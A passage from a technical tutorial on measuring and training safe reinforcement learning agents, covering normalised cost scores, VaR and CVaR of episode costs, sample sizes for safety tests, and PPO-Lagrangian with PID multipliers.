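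Dividing by the limit gives a score that is easier to interpret for a single environment but can mislead when averaged across several. An agent that scores 0.5 in one environment and 1.5 in another averages 1.00, as if it met the limit. The older violation score avoids this because it never falls below zero, so a cost below the limit in one environment can't offset a cost above it in another. In Ji and colleagues' results, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 0.69 over ten environments but exceeded the limit in three of them. Such averages are more useful when reported with the number of environments in which each method exceeds the limit.

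They also divided the average normalised return by the average normalised cost to get a single score per algorithm. This ratio doesn't take the cost limit into account. An agent with a return of 0.9 and a cost of 0.9 scores 1, while an agent with a return of 0.2 and a cost of 0.1 scores 2, although both meet the limit and the first gets more than four times as much reward.

The scaling is also common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data instead of its own trial and error. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a small constant to both the cost and the limit, so the score is still defined when the limit is 0. In that case, however, the score depends heavily on the constant. A cost of 3 scores 4 with a constant of 1, and 31 with a constant of 0.1. For returns, the benchmark subtracts the lowest return recorded for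 the task and divides by the range between the lowest and highest, which avoids dividing by a tiny PPO score.

The limits vary too. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for two other suites. A score of 1.2 therefore means 12 unsafe steps per episode in its Safety-Gymnasium results and 30 in those of Ji and colleagues.

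### Ranking agents

Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that exceeded the cost limit below every agent that met it. Between two agents that meet the limit after the same amount of training, one dominates the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure.

Under a cost limit of 25, an agent with an average cost of 5 and a return of zero ranks above one with an average cost of 26 and a high return. If the limit is a real safety requirement, this ranking is right, because no amount of reward should excuse exceeding it. But in most benchmark papers the limit is only a convention, and then it is hard to see why one extra unsafe step in 1,000 should matter more than whether the agent can do the task.

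Average cost is rarely measured precisely enough to distinguish 26 from a limit of 25. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, an average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 9.5, so a measured 26 is compatible with a true average well below 25. Ray and colleagues partly allowed for this when comparing algorithms across environments by requiring the average violation to be zero or "within noise of zero".

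Among agents that meet the limit, there is often none that dominates all the others. For example, an agent with a return of 20 and a cost rate of 0.020 neither dominates nor is dominated by one with a return of 15 and a cost rate of 0.012. A robot that has not moved since the start of training has a cost rate of zero, so an agent that takes even one unsafe step can't dominate it, however high that agent's return. Papers that rank all compliant agents by return add a preference that isn't part of the dominance rule.

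The cost rate is also in some tension with Ray and colleagues' case for constraints, which rests partly on the claim that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which further reductions in cost no longer make a system meaningfully safer. Yet every reduction in cost improves the cost rate, even far below the limit. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the limit d as the requirement for the finished policy and the cost rate as a measure of harm during training. That seems sensible for a robot that learns among people, since every collision during training can still hurt someone.

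### Learning with discounted costs, scoring without discounts

The scores use undiscounted costs, but the algorithms usually learn from discounted ones. Ji and colleagues define their constraint with a discounted sum, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 25. If the cost per step is at most 1, this sum can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Their velocity results include average episode costs above 900, so the reported costs must be undiscounted.

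Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, point out that the limit and the cost have to be on the same scale. If a robot is unsafe on a constant share p of its steps, its expected discounted cost over T steps is

> p(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

With p = 0.025, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, an undiscounted limit of 25 corresponds to a discounted limit of 2.5. Comparing the discounted cost with 25 by mistake would allow the robot to be unsafe on a quarter of its steps, or 250 per episode. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts its limit of 10 percent unsafe steps to a discounted cost of 10, which agrees with the formula at γ = 0.99.

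The conversion is reliable only if unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode. Three unsafe steps at the start have a discounted cost of 2.97, which exceeds the converted limit of 2.5. A robot that is safe for 500 steps and unsafe for the next 500 has a discounted cost of 0.65 and meets the converted limit, even though it takes twenty times as many unsafe steps as the original limit allows.

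Many implementations avoid the conversion by using the undiscounted total cost of completed episodes to judge whether the policy's cost is too high. Lim and Yoo explain that this works less well on a GPU that runs thousands of environments in parallel, because each update may use only a short stretch of each episode, and it's possible that no episode has finished. Even when one does finish, part of its cost comes from older versions of the policy.

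They solve this by starting the environments at different points in the episode. For example, if each stretch lasts 20 steps and an episode lasts 1,000, 50 groups of environments together cover a whole episode. Adding up the groups' average costs gives an estimate of the episode cost based only on actions chosen by the current policy. Older policies still influence the states in which the stretches begin, so Lim and Yoo add a safety margin to the estimate before comparing it with the limit.

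Discounting still affects the critic, but this matters less than the example of the late unsafe steps suggests, because the critic predicts costs from the current step onwards. A collision at step 900 counts almost in full when the algorithm evaluates the actions just before it. Discounting mainly reduces the weight of costs that come hundreds of steps after an action. In a task such as PointGoal1, where a robot enters a hazard soon after steering towards it, the effect is probably small.

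Setting γ to 1 would remove the mismatch but can make learning unstable. A critic typically learns by adding the current cost to its prediction for the next state. Errors in that prediction shrink a little at each step back in time if γ is below 1, but carry over in full if γ is 1. *SaFormer* (2023) compared its method with two offline Q-learning methods, which choose actions using learned estimates of Q. Both were extremely unstable and failed to meet the limit when costs were not discounted. PPO learns differently and from fresh data, so it may be less affected.

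## Measuring the worst episodes: value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Two policies with the same average cost can carry different risks. Suppose policy A takes exactly 20 unsafe steps in every episode, while policy B takes none in 90 percent of episodes and 200 in the other 10 percent. Both have an average episode cost of 20, so both meet an average-cost limit of d = 25, but B exceeds 25 in one episode out of ten and A never does. Violation probability, value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) all distinguish the two policies. VaR and CVaR come from finance, where they measure potential portfolio losses.

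### Three measures of costly episodes

The violation probability, P(C > d), is the share of episodes whose cost C exceeds the limit d. With d = 25, it is 0 for A and 0.10 for B.

VaR starts from a share of episodes, the tail share ε, and gives a cost level:

> VaR_ε = the smallest η for which P(C > η) ≤ ε

With ε = 0.05, policy B has a VaR of 200, the lowest level that at most 5 percent of its episodes exceed. Ten percent of its episodes exceed any level from 0 up to just below 200, and none exceed 200. With ε = 0.10, the VaR drops to 0 because the 10 percent of episodes that exceed 0 are within the permitted share.

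As Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, note, a limit on VaR is the same condition as a limit on violation probability:

> VaR_ε ≤ d exactly when P(C > d) ≤ ε

VaR is at most d exactly when at most a share ε of episodes exceeds d. If VaR is at most d, every episode that exceeds d also exceeds VaR, and at most a share ε of episodes does that. Conversely, if at most a share ε exceeds d, VaR can't be higher than d, because VaR is the smallest level that at most a share ε of episodes exceeds. Policy B fails both conditions at ε = 0.05 and meets both at ε = 0.10.

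CVaR is the average cost of the worst share ε of episodes. At ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.10, the worst episodes of B all cost 200, so its CVaR is 200. At ε = 0.20, half of the worst episodes cost 200 and half cost nothing, so the CVaR is 100. At ε = 1, the average includes every episode, so CVaR equals the mean cost.

| Tail share ε | VaR of A | CVaR of A | VaR of B | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
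| 0.10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

At ε = 0.10, B has a lower VaR than A, even though B has the disastrous episodes. If those episodes had a cost of 1,000 instead of 200, B's CVaR would rise to 1,000 but its VaR would still be 0, because VaR depends on how many episodes exceed a given level and not on how far they exceed it.

Many descriptions define CVaR as the average cost of the episodes above VaR, which is correct only if no single cost value has a noticeable probability. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, call this definition a popular mistake and explain that CVaR sometimes has to include only part of a group of equal outcomes. Policy B at ε = 0.20 is an example. Its CVaR is 100, the average over all the costly episodes and one ninth of the zero-cost ones. Averaging only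 the episodes above its VaR of 0 gives 200, and averaging those at or above 0, which are all of them, gives 20. Such ties are normal in safety benchmarks because episode costs are whole numbers and many episodes cost exactly 0.

### What a limit on each measure guarantees

A limit on the mean does give some protection against costly episodes. Every episode that costs at least a contributes at least a to the average. This gives Markov's inequality, which holds for any cost that is never negative:

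> P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a

If the mean cost is at most 25, then at most 10 percent of episodes can have a cost of 250 or more. The coin-toss policy described earlier reaches this bound exactly, with a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten. The inequality rules out very little for costs just above the limit. The smallest whole-number cost that violates the limit is 26, and a policy with a mean of 25 can have that cost in 25/26, or 96 percent, of its episodes. A limit on the mean alone would have to be 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 to guarantee that at most 5 percent of episodes exceed 25.

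The same reasoning works for CVaR. If a share q of episodes have a cost of at least a, and q is no larger than ε, these episodes contribute at least qa/ε to CVaR. With CVaR at most 25 and ε = 0.05, at most 0.05 × 25/250 = 0.5 percent of episodes can have a cost of 250 or more. The table gives the largest share of episodes that each limit allows when each step has a cost of 0 or 1 and episodes last 1,000 steps.

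| Limit of 25 on | Episodes costing 26 or more | 250 or more | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 96% | 10% | 2.5% |
| VaR, ε = 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| CVaR, ε = 0.05 | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.125% |

Compared with a limit on the mean, a limit on VaR therefore allows far fewer small violations but twice as many episodes in which every step is unsafe. A policy with a cost of 25 in 95 percent of episodes and 1,000 in the rest meets the VaR limit, even though its mean cost is 73.75. CVaR is never below the mean or VaR at the same ε, so keeping CVaR within a limit keeps the other two within it as well.

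Real policies rarely come close to Markov's worst case, but they can meet a limit on average and still violate it often, as the driving policy in *Feasible Actor-Critic* did. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a cost distribution whose mean meets the limit although much of the distribution lies beyond it.

### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

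Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the worst episodes first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that a minimisation gives the same result without that step:

> CVaR_ε = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺] / ε }

Here (C − η)⁺ is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds η, or 0 if it doesn't. If exactly a fraction ε of episodes have a cost above η, dividing the expected excess by ε gives the average excess of those episodes, and adding η gives their average cost, which is CVaR. Any other η gives a result at least as high, so the minimum over η is CVaR.

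For policy B and a level η between 0 and 200, the expected excess is 0.10 × (200 − η). The formula then gives these values:

| η | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The CVaR is the lowest number in each column, which is 200, 200 and 100 respectively. The VaR is the smallest η that gives this minimum, which is 200 in the first column and 0 in the other two. In the middle column, every η from 0 to 200 gives the minimum, so a program that returns an arbitrary minimising η could report a VaR of, say, 137 for a policy whose costs are only ever 0 or 200.

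Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 proof assumes a distribution without jumps, which excludes policy B and nearly every benchmark. Their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), extended the theory to discrete outcomes.

The formula is useful mainly for training. For any fixed η, the expression inside the brackets is an ordinary average, so an algorithm can estimate it from sampled episodes and adjust η together with the policy. Sorting the episodes is just as easy for evaluating a finished policy.

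### Estimating the tail from evaluation episodes

To measure the tail, a tester stops training, runs the policy for N episodes and records each episode cost. With N = 100 and ε = 0.05, the calculation is short:

- The violation probability is the number of episodes that cost more than d, divided by 100.
- The CVaR is the average of the five highest costs.
- The VaR is the sixth-highest cost, because at most five episodes exceed it.

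*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001), whose title is another name for CVaR, uses the fifth-highest cost as VaR. The two versions usually differ little, but if exactly five of B's episodes have a cost of 200, this version gives a VaR of 200 and the other gives 0. When εN is not a whole number, CVaR includes a fraction of an episode. For 50 episodes and ε = 0.05, εN is 2.5, so CVaR is the sum of the two highest costs and half the third-highest, all divided by 2.5.

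Policy B shows how much luck affects these estimates. In a sample of 100 episodes, an average of 10 cost 200. If the sample contains six or more of these, the estimated VaR at ε = 0.05 is 200, which is correct. If it contains five or fewer, which happens about 6 percent of the time, the estimate is 0. The CVaR estimate falls more gradually. It is still 200 with five costly episodes in the sample, 160 with four and 120 with three.

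Ji and colleagues average each test result over ten evaluation episodes, which is too few to estimate VaR or CVaR. At ε = 0.05, the tail of a ten-episode sample is half an episode, so VaR and CVaR both equal the highest cost in the sample. In 35 percent of such tests, policy B would incur no cost in any of the ten episodes.

An estimate of the tail therefore needs a confidence interval. If 7 of 100 episodes exceed the limit, the standard exact method for counts gives a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 14 percent. The relative error, which is the standard error divided by the violation probability p, is √((1 − p)/(pN)) for N episodes, so it grows as violations become rarer. With p = 0.02 and 100 episodes it is 70 percent, and reducing it to 10 percent takes 4,900 episodes. Tangri and Calliess show that, under some distributional assumptions, the squared relative error of CVaR similarly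 grows in proportion to 1/(εN). Roughly speaking, only the εN episodes in the tail provide information about it.

Calculating CVaR from the mean and standard deviation of all N costs can underestimate it, because this method assumes that the costs follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, CVaR at ε = 0.05 is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. For policy B, which has a standard deviation of 60, this gives 144 instead of 200. The assumption also implies that about one episode in 740 costs 200 or more, when the true figure is one in ten.

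The error from assuming a normal distribution can be much larger for a policy that is usually well below the limit. Tangri and Calliess trained policies in two robot tasks to keep the violation probability under 2 percent, and by the end the limit was typically 5 to 6 standard deviations above the average cost. A normal distribution then predicts about one violation in a billion episodes in one task and one in ten million in the other. The measured rates were roughly 2 million and 30,000 times higher, respectively. Gao and colleagues also found that a normal distribution fits the cost tail poorly, and they got a closer fit with the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values beyond a high threshold.

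*Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey of tail risk in planning and control, stresses that all episodes must come from the same distribution, whatever the method. Episodes from the last part of training don't qualify, because the policy was still changing. The test should also choose actions the same way the policy will afterwards, since sampling actions can produce a different tail from always taking the mean action. The resulting interval describes a single trained policy and leaves out variation between seeds.

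### How many clean episodes are enough

A test without any violations may be only weak evidence of safety. If each episode has a 2 percent chance of a violation, the chance of seeing none in 100 episodes is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent. At 95 percent confidence, 100 episodes without a violation show only that the violation probability is at most 3 percent.

To support "at most 2 percent", a violation probability above 0.02 must have less than a 5 percent chance of producing a clean test. The required number of episodes follows from (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, where δ is the accepted chance of error:

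> N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the result is 148.3, so the test needs 149 episodes. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the same formula for the minimum number of samples needed to bound VaR. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) also gets 149 runs for its test of a three-robot system.

The clean test is harsh on good policies. A policy with a true violation probability of 1 percent, half of what the claim allows, gets through 149 episodes without a violation only 22 percent of the time. A longer test can permit a few violations and still support the same claim:

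| Claim, at 95% confidence | No violations | At most 1 | At most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C > d) ≤ 0.10 | 29 episodes | 46 | 61 |
| P(C > d) ≤ 0.05 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| P(C > d) ≤ 0.02 | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| P(C > d) ≤ 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to pick a cell before starting. If the tester runs 149 episodes, sees one violation and then extends the test to 236 episodes, the policy gets two chances to pass, so the real confidence is below 95 percent.

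The table can also be used to bound VaR when there is no limit to test. After 59 episodes, the highest observed cost is an upper bound on VaR at ε = 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. After 93 episodes, the second-highest cost can be used as the bound, and after 124, the third-highest. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) applies this method to robot policies, using the binomial distribution to choose which of the sorted costs to use as the bound.

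No such bound exists for CVaR or the mean unless the tester knows the highest possible cost, because a sample can always miss an episode with an extremely high cost. Suppose a policy's cost is 0 in 999 of 1,000 episodes and 1,000 in the remaining one. Its CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 20, but a test of 100 episodes has a 90 percent chance of showing only zeros. In Safety Gym, the highest possible cost of a 1,000-step episode is known to be 1,000. Even so, the CVaR bound in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* requires at least 600 episodes at ε = 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, compared with 59 for VaR.

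### Choosing between VaR and CVaR

The case for VaR is that it is easy to test and easy to understand. A designer, a regulator or a customer can understand a requirement such as "at most 5 percent of episodes exceed 25 unsafe steps" and check it by counting. Sarykalin and colleagues add that VaR's insensitivity to the far tail is an advantage when the data there are poor, because a few extreme outcomes can't distort it.

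Sarykalin and colleagues also describe a study by Yamai and Yoshiba, who simulated 10,000 samples of 1,000 losses each. VaR estimates were generally more stable than CVaR estimates at the same level, especially for heavy-tailed distributions. Sarykalin and colleagues consider this comparison flawed because, at the same level, CVaR covers a more extreme part of the distribution. A fair test would compare VaR and CVaR at levels where they have the same value, as in one credit-risk example where CVaR for the worst 5 percent equalled VaR for the worst 1 percent.

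The main objection to VaR is that it ignores how large the losses beyond it are. In *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori point out that VaR at 5 percent is the smallest loss among the worst 5 percent of cases. In their example, a portfolio that loses exactly 100 euros in each of those cases has the same VaR, 100 euros, as one that can lose any amount from 100 euros upwards.

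A limit on VaR also creates an incentive problem for a learning agent. Once an episode reaches a cost of 26, it counts as a violation, and further cost doesn't make it count for more. If crossing hazards earns reward, the best policy is then to keep crossing them until the episode ends. Under a limit on CVaR, each further unsafe step in one of the worst episodes still raises the measured risk.

CVaR is also coherent, which means that it satisfies four conditions that Artzner and colleagues set out for measures of financial risk in the late 1990s. In terms of cost:

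- If one cost is never higher than another, its risk is not higher either.
- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- Adding a fixed amount to every cost adds that amount to the risk.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last condition, subadditivity. Suppose a robot spends 100 steps in hazards in 4 percent of episodes and touches vases for 100 steps in a different 4 percent. At ε = 0.05, each cost has a VaR of 0, but the total cost is 100 in 8 percent of episodes, so its VaR is 100. CVaR is 80 for each cost and 100 for the total, which is less than the 160 from adding the two separate CVaRs. Acerbi and colleagues found the same effect in VaR with two bonds that never default together. Each bond had a VaR of 8.9, but a portfolio of both had a VaR of 27.8.

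Acerbi and Tasche thought this failure so serious that they refused to call VaR a measure of risk. Their main example is a bank that sets aside capital for each branch and needs the total to cover the whole bank. The argument is weaker for a robot with a single cost, because there is nothing to add up. It matters when a designer sets separate limits for hazards, vases and gremlins, because the designer can infer little about the total from meeting every VaR limit.

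CVaR is also easier to minimise in finance than in reinforcement learning. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that minimising CVaR is a convex problem, in which any local minimum is also a global one, if the loss is a convex function of the decision. A portfolio meets this condition because its loss is a weighted sum of the losses on its assets. The episode cost of a neural-network policy is not a convex function of the network's weights, so neither VaR nor CVaR makes training easy.

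The choice of measure should depend on the purpose of the test. If all violations are about equally bad, for example because the task fails once a limit is exceeded, violation probability is the natural measure. If harm grows with each unsafe step, CVaR is better. A limit on VaR is equivalent to a limit on violation probability, so a paper that reports violation probability with an interval, plus CVaR, doesn't need to test VaR separately.

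### Reading results from different papers

Some papers on risk-averse learning measure the tail of the return instead of the tail of the cost, so their worst episodes are those with the lowest return, which may be safe. Suppose B's costly episodes earn a return of 25 because the agent drives straight through hazards, while its safe episodes earn 15. The worst 10 percent of episodes by return then contain no unsafe steps. Raising the return of those episodes makes the agent more reliable at its task, but not necessarily safer.

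*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to the costs of single steps, pooled over time and episodes, rather than to episode totals. With 0-or-1 costs and no discounting, this measure is the same for policies A and B in the example. Both are unsafe on 2 percent of all steps, so the worst 5 percent of steps have an average cost of 0.4 for each policy.

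The level of VaR or CVaR causes more confusion, because some authors state the share of outcomes in the tail and others the share outside it:

| Source | Symbol | Meaning | Value for the worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangri and Calliess | ε | Share in the tail | 0.05 |
| Acerbi and Tasche | α | Share in the tail | 0.05 |
| Lee and colleagues | β | Share in the tail | 0.05 |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | β | Share outside the tail | 0.95 |
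| Sarykalin and colleagues | α | Share outside the tail | 0.95 |
| Gao and colleagues | μ | Share outside the tail | 0.95 |

The same letter can have opposite meanings, as α and β do here. The formula for CVaR usually shows which meaning applies. If it divides the expected excess by β, β is the share in the tail, and if it divides by 1 − β, β is the share outside it.

Entering the confidence level in a program that expects the tail share can reverse a result. If someone enters 0.95, the program averages the worst 95 percent of episodes, which gives nearly the mean of all episodes. For policy B this average is 0.10 × 200/0.95 ≈ 21, so B appears to meet a limit of 25, although its correct value of 200 exceeds that limit by 175.

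Sarykalin and colleagues call α the confidence level, which can also be confused with the confidence of a statistical test. The two are independent. A tester can bound the 95 percent VaR with 99 percent confidence, which requires 90 episodes, or with 95 percent confidence, which requires 59.

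## Setting up PPO and PPO-Lagrangian baselines

Most comparisons include two baselines, unconstrained PPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Unconstrained PPO ignores the cost and shows what the robot does when only reward counts. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty on cost. Both are simple to run, but PPO-Lagrangian is sensitive to how fast the penalty adjusts, and tuning it badly makes competing methods look better than they are.

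### One PPO update

PPO is an on-policy method, meaning it learns only from data collected with the current policy. It repeats a four-stage cycle until training ends.

First, the agent runs the current policy and collects a batch of steps. For each step, the program stores the observation, the action, the reward, the cost and the probability the policy gave the action. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, so a run of 10 million steps has about 333 updates.

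Second, the program estimates the advantage of each action, usually with generalized advantage estimation. It starts from the critic's one-step error, which is how much better things went than the critic predicted:

> δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)
>
> Âₜ = δₜ + (γκ)δₜ₊₁ + (γκ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The factor κ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate depends on later rewards. At κ = 0 it relies entirely on the critic's next prediction, which may be wrong, while at κ = 1 it adds up all the later rewards, which are noisy. With the common values γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.97, an error's weight halves about every 17 steps.

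Third, the program adjusts the policy to increase the clipped objective from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO. Let z be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The objective is the average over the batch of

> min( z·Â, clip(z, 1 − h, 1 + h)·Â )

The clip function replaces any z outside the range from 1 − h to 1 + h with the nearest endpoint. Papers usually write ε for h, which is unrelated to the tail share. The table shows four cases with h = 0.2.

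| Advantage Â | Ratio z | z·Â | Clipped version | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| +3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

In the second row, the good action is already 50 percent more likely than before, and making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective. In the third row, the bad action is already half as likely, and making it even less likely doesn't increase the objective either. In the last row, a bad action has become more likely. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty, so making the action less likely again still increases the objective.

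Fourth, the program makes several passes over the same batch. Clipping removes the incentive to move z out of its range, but z can still leave that range because a change that suits one state also shifts the probabilities in others. Ray and colleagues therefore used early stopping. In its usual form, the program measures after each pass how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and skips the remaining passes if the distance exceeds a threshold. It then discards the batch and collects a new one. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a computationally light approximation to a trust region, which is a hard limit on the size of each policy change. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), enforces such a limit but needs more computation.

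### Why run PPO without a constraint

Ray and colleagues ran PPO without a constraint to show that their environments were not trivially safe and to get reference values for their normalised scores. Across all 18 constrained environments, PPO-Lagrangian earned on average 24 percent of PPO's return and removed 97 percent of PPO's excess cost. It earned 35 percent of the return in level 1 environments and 13 percent in level 2. With the Doggo robot, it earned none of PPO's return, although PPO could make Doggo walk to its goals.

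PPO's return serves as a reference point, but other unconstrained methods can earn more. In the Point environments, unconstrained TRPO earned 1.44 times as much as unconstrained PPO. Measured against TRPO, the same PPO-Lagrangian agents would have kept roughly a quarter of the return there instead of a third. A poorly trained PPO baseline therefore inflates the normalised return of every other method. The baseline should have the same network, batch size and number of training steps as the constrained runs, so that the constraint is the only difference.

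### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

The method turns the constrained problem into a contest between the policy and the multiplier λ:

> maximise over policies, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J_r − λ(J_c − d)

Training updates the policy to raise this quantity and λ to lower it. If the average cost J_c is above the limit d, increasing λ lowers the quantity, so λ rises. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of constraint violation.

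*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that PPO can work with any objective in its inner loop, so few changes to the code are necessary. One update in the version of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, goes as follows:

1. Collect a batch and average the undiscounted costs of the completed episodes to estimate J_c.
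2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is its step size.
3. Estimate a reward advantage A_r with the reward critic and a cost advantage A_c with the cost critic.
4. Combine them into A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ).
5. Update the policy with PPO, using the combined advantage, and update both critics.

Some earlier methods used a single critic and subtracted λ times the cost from the reward, so the critic's predictions went out of date whenever λ changed. Because λ may change quickly, Stooke and colleagues used separate critics for reward and cost, each predicting a quantity that doesn't depend on λ.

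The divisor 1 + λ keeps the size of the policy update steady. For the left turn in the earlier example, with advantages of +3 for reward and +5 for cost, λ = 9 gives a combined advantage of (3 − 45)/10 = −4.2. Without the divisor it would be −42, which could change the policy far too much in one update. The divisor never changes the sign of the combined advantage, so it doesn't affect which actions become more likely.

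The version of PPO-Lagrangian in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves it out, uses a separate multiplier for each of several costs, and updates the multipliers after the policy instead of before.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

A simple model shows what the multiplier does over several updates. Suppose each policy update changes the average episode cost by 10 × (1 − λ). The cost then rises when λ is below 1, because the reward outweighs the penalty, and falls when λ is above 1. Let d = 25 and η = 0.02, and let λ start at 0 with a first measured cost of 30.

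The first update gives λ = 0 + 0.02 × (30 − 25) = 0.10. The cost then changes by 10 × 0.90 = 9, to 39. The second update gives λ = 0.10 + 0.02 × 14 = 0.38, and the cost rises by another 6.2. Continuing in this way gives:

| Update | Measured cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 39.0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 47.4 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 45.0 | 1.63 |
| 6 | 38.7 | 1.91 |
| 7 | 29.7 | 2.00 |
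| 8 | 19.7 | 1.89 |
| 9 | 10.7 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.20 |
| 11 | 2.6 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 5.1 | 0.36 |
| 13 | 11.6 | 0.09 |
| 14 | 20.7 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 30.7 | 0.11 |

The right value of λ is 1, but λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit of 25. By the time the cost is back under the limit, λ is near 2 and pushes the cost almost to zero. λ then stays above 1 for several more updates, although the robot is already too cautious. The cycle starts again by update 15. The cost peaks at update 4 and λ at update 7, about a quarter of a cycle later. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag in DoggoButton1.

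The cost rate does not show instability of this kind. The 14 measured costs in one cycle average 25.0, exactly the limit. Unless λ is held at zero, its total change equals η times the sum of the excesses J_c − d, so if λ returns to its starting value, the average excess must be zero.

Updating λ after the policy instead of before it adds one more update of delay. In this model, the swings would then grow by about 10 percent per update until the cost or λ reached zero. The model exaggerates the problem because it leaves out whatever damps the swings in real training. It also leaves out noise, which makes real swings less regular.

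The lag also has a theoretical reason. Stooke and colleagues point out that proofs that the method converges rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

The multiplier can also rise much faster than it falls. With d = 25 and episode costs between 0 and 1,000, one update can raise λ by up to 975η but lower it by at most 25η. Ten early updates at an average cost of 275 raise λ by 2,500η. Undoing that takes 100 updates with no unsafe steps, or 3 million of the usual 10 million steps.

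### The PID multiplier

Stooke and colleagues recognised the plain update as a standard tool from control engineering, an integral controller, whose output depends on the sum of past errors. Engineers usually combine it with two other terms to make a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. The PID multiplier starts with I = 0 and calculates at each update:

> Δ = J_c − d
>
> I ← max(0, I + Δ)
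>
> D = max(0, J_c − previous J_c)
>
> λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

The user chooses the constant gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the plain update with step size K_I.

The proportional term responds to the current excess and is zero once the cost is back at the limit. Adding K_P = 0.05 to the model above changes the first λ from 0.10 to 0.35. The cost then peaks at 37.5 instead of 47.4, falls below 25 at the ninth measurement and stays within 1 of the limit afterwards. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even before the cost reaches the limit. It is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows an improvement. The integral term is still necessary because the other two are zero when the cost is steady at the limit, and without a penalty the cost would rise again.

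The mathematics is that of a spring with friction. If x stands for the policy's parameters, f for the negative of the return, g for the excess cost and α for the speed of the multiplier, the plain method follows

> ẍ + Aẋ + α·g(x)·∇g(x) = 0

where dots mark rates of change and ∇g is the direction in which the excess grows fastest. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit like a spring. The matrix A acts as friction, and depends on the curvature of f and g. With little friction, the policy swings back and forth across the limit. A proportional term of strength β changes A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ, which can add friction but never remove it.

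Stooke and colleagues tested their method on Safety Gym in 2020, using PPO and a policy network with memory. With the plain multiplier, the cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most environments. In DoggoButton1, adding a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. They also varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoGoal2 and DoggoButton1, with four runs per setting, and added up the excess cost over training. The proportional term reduced this total in all four environments whenever K_I was below 0.1.

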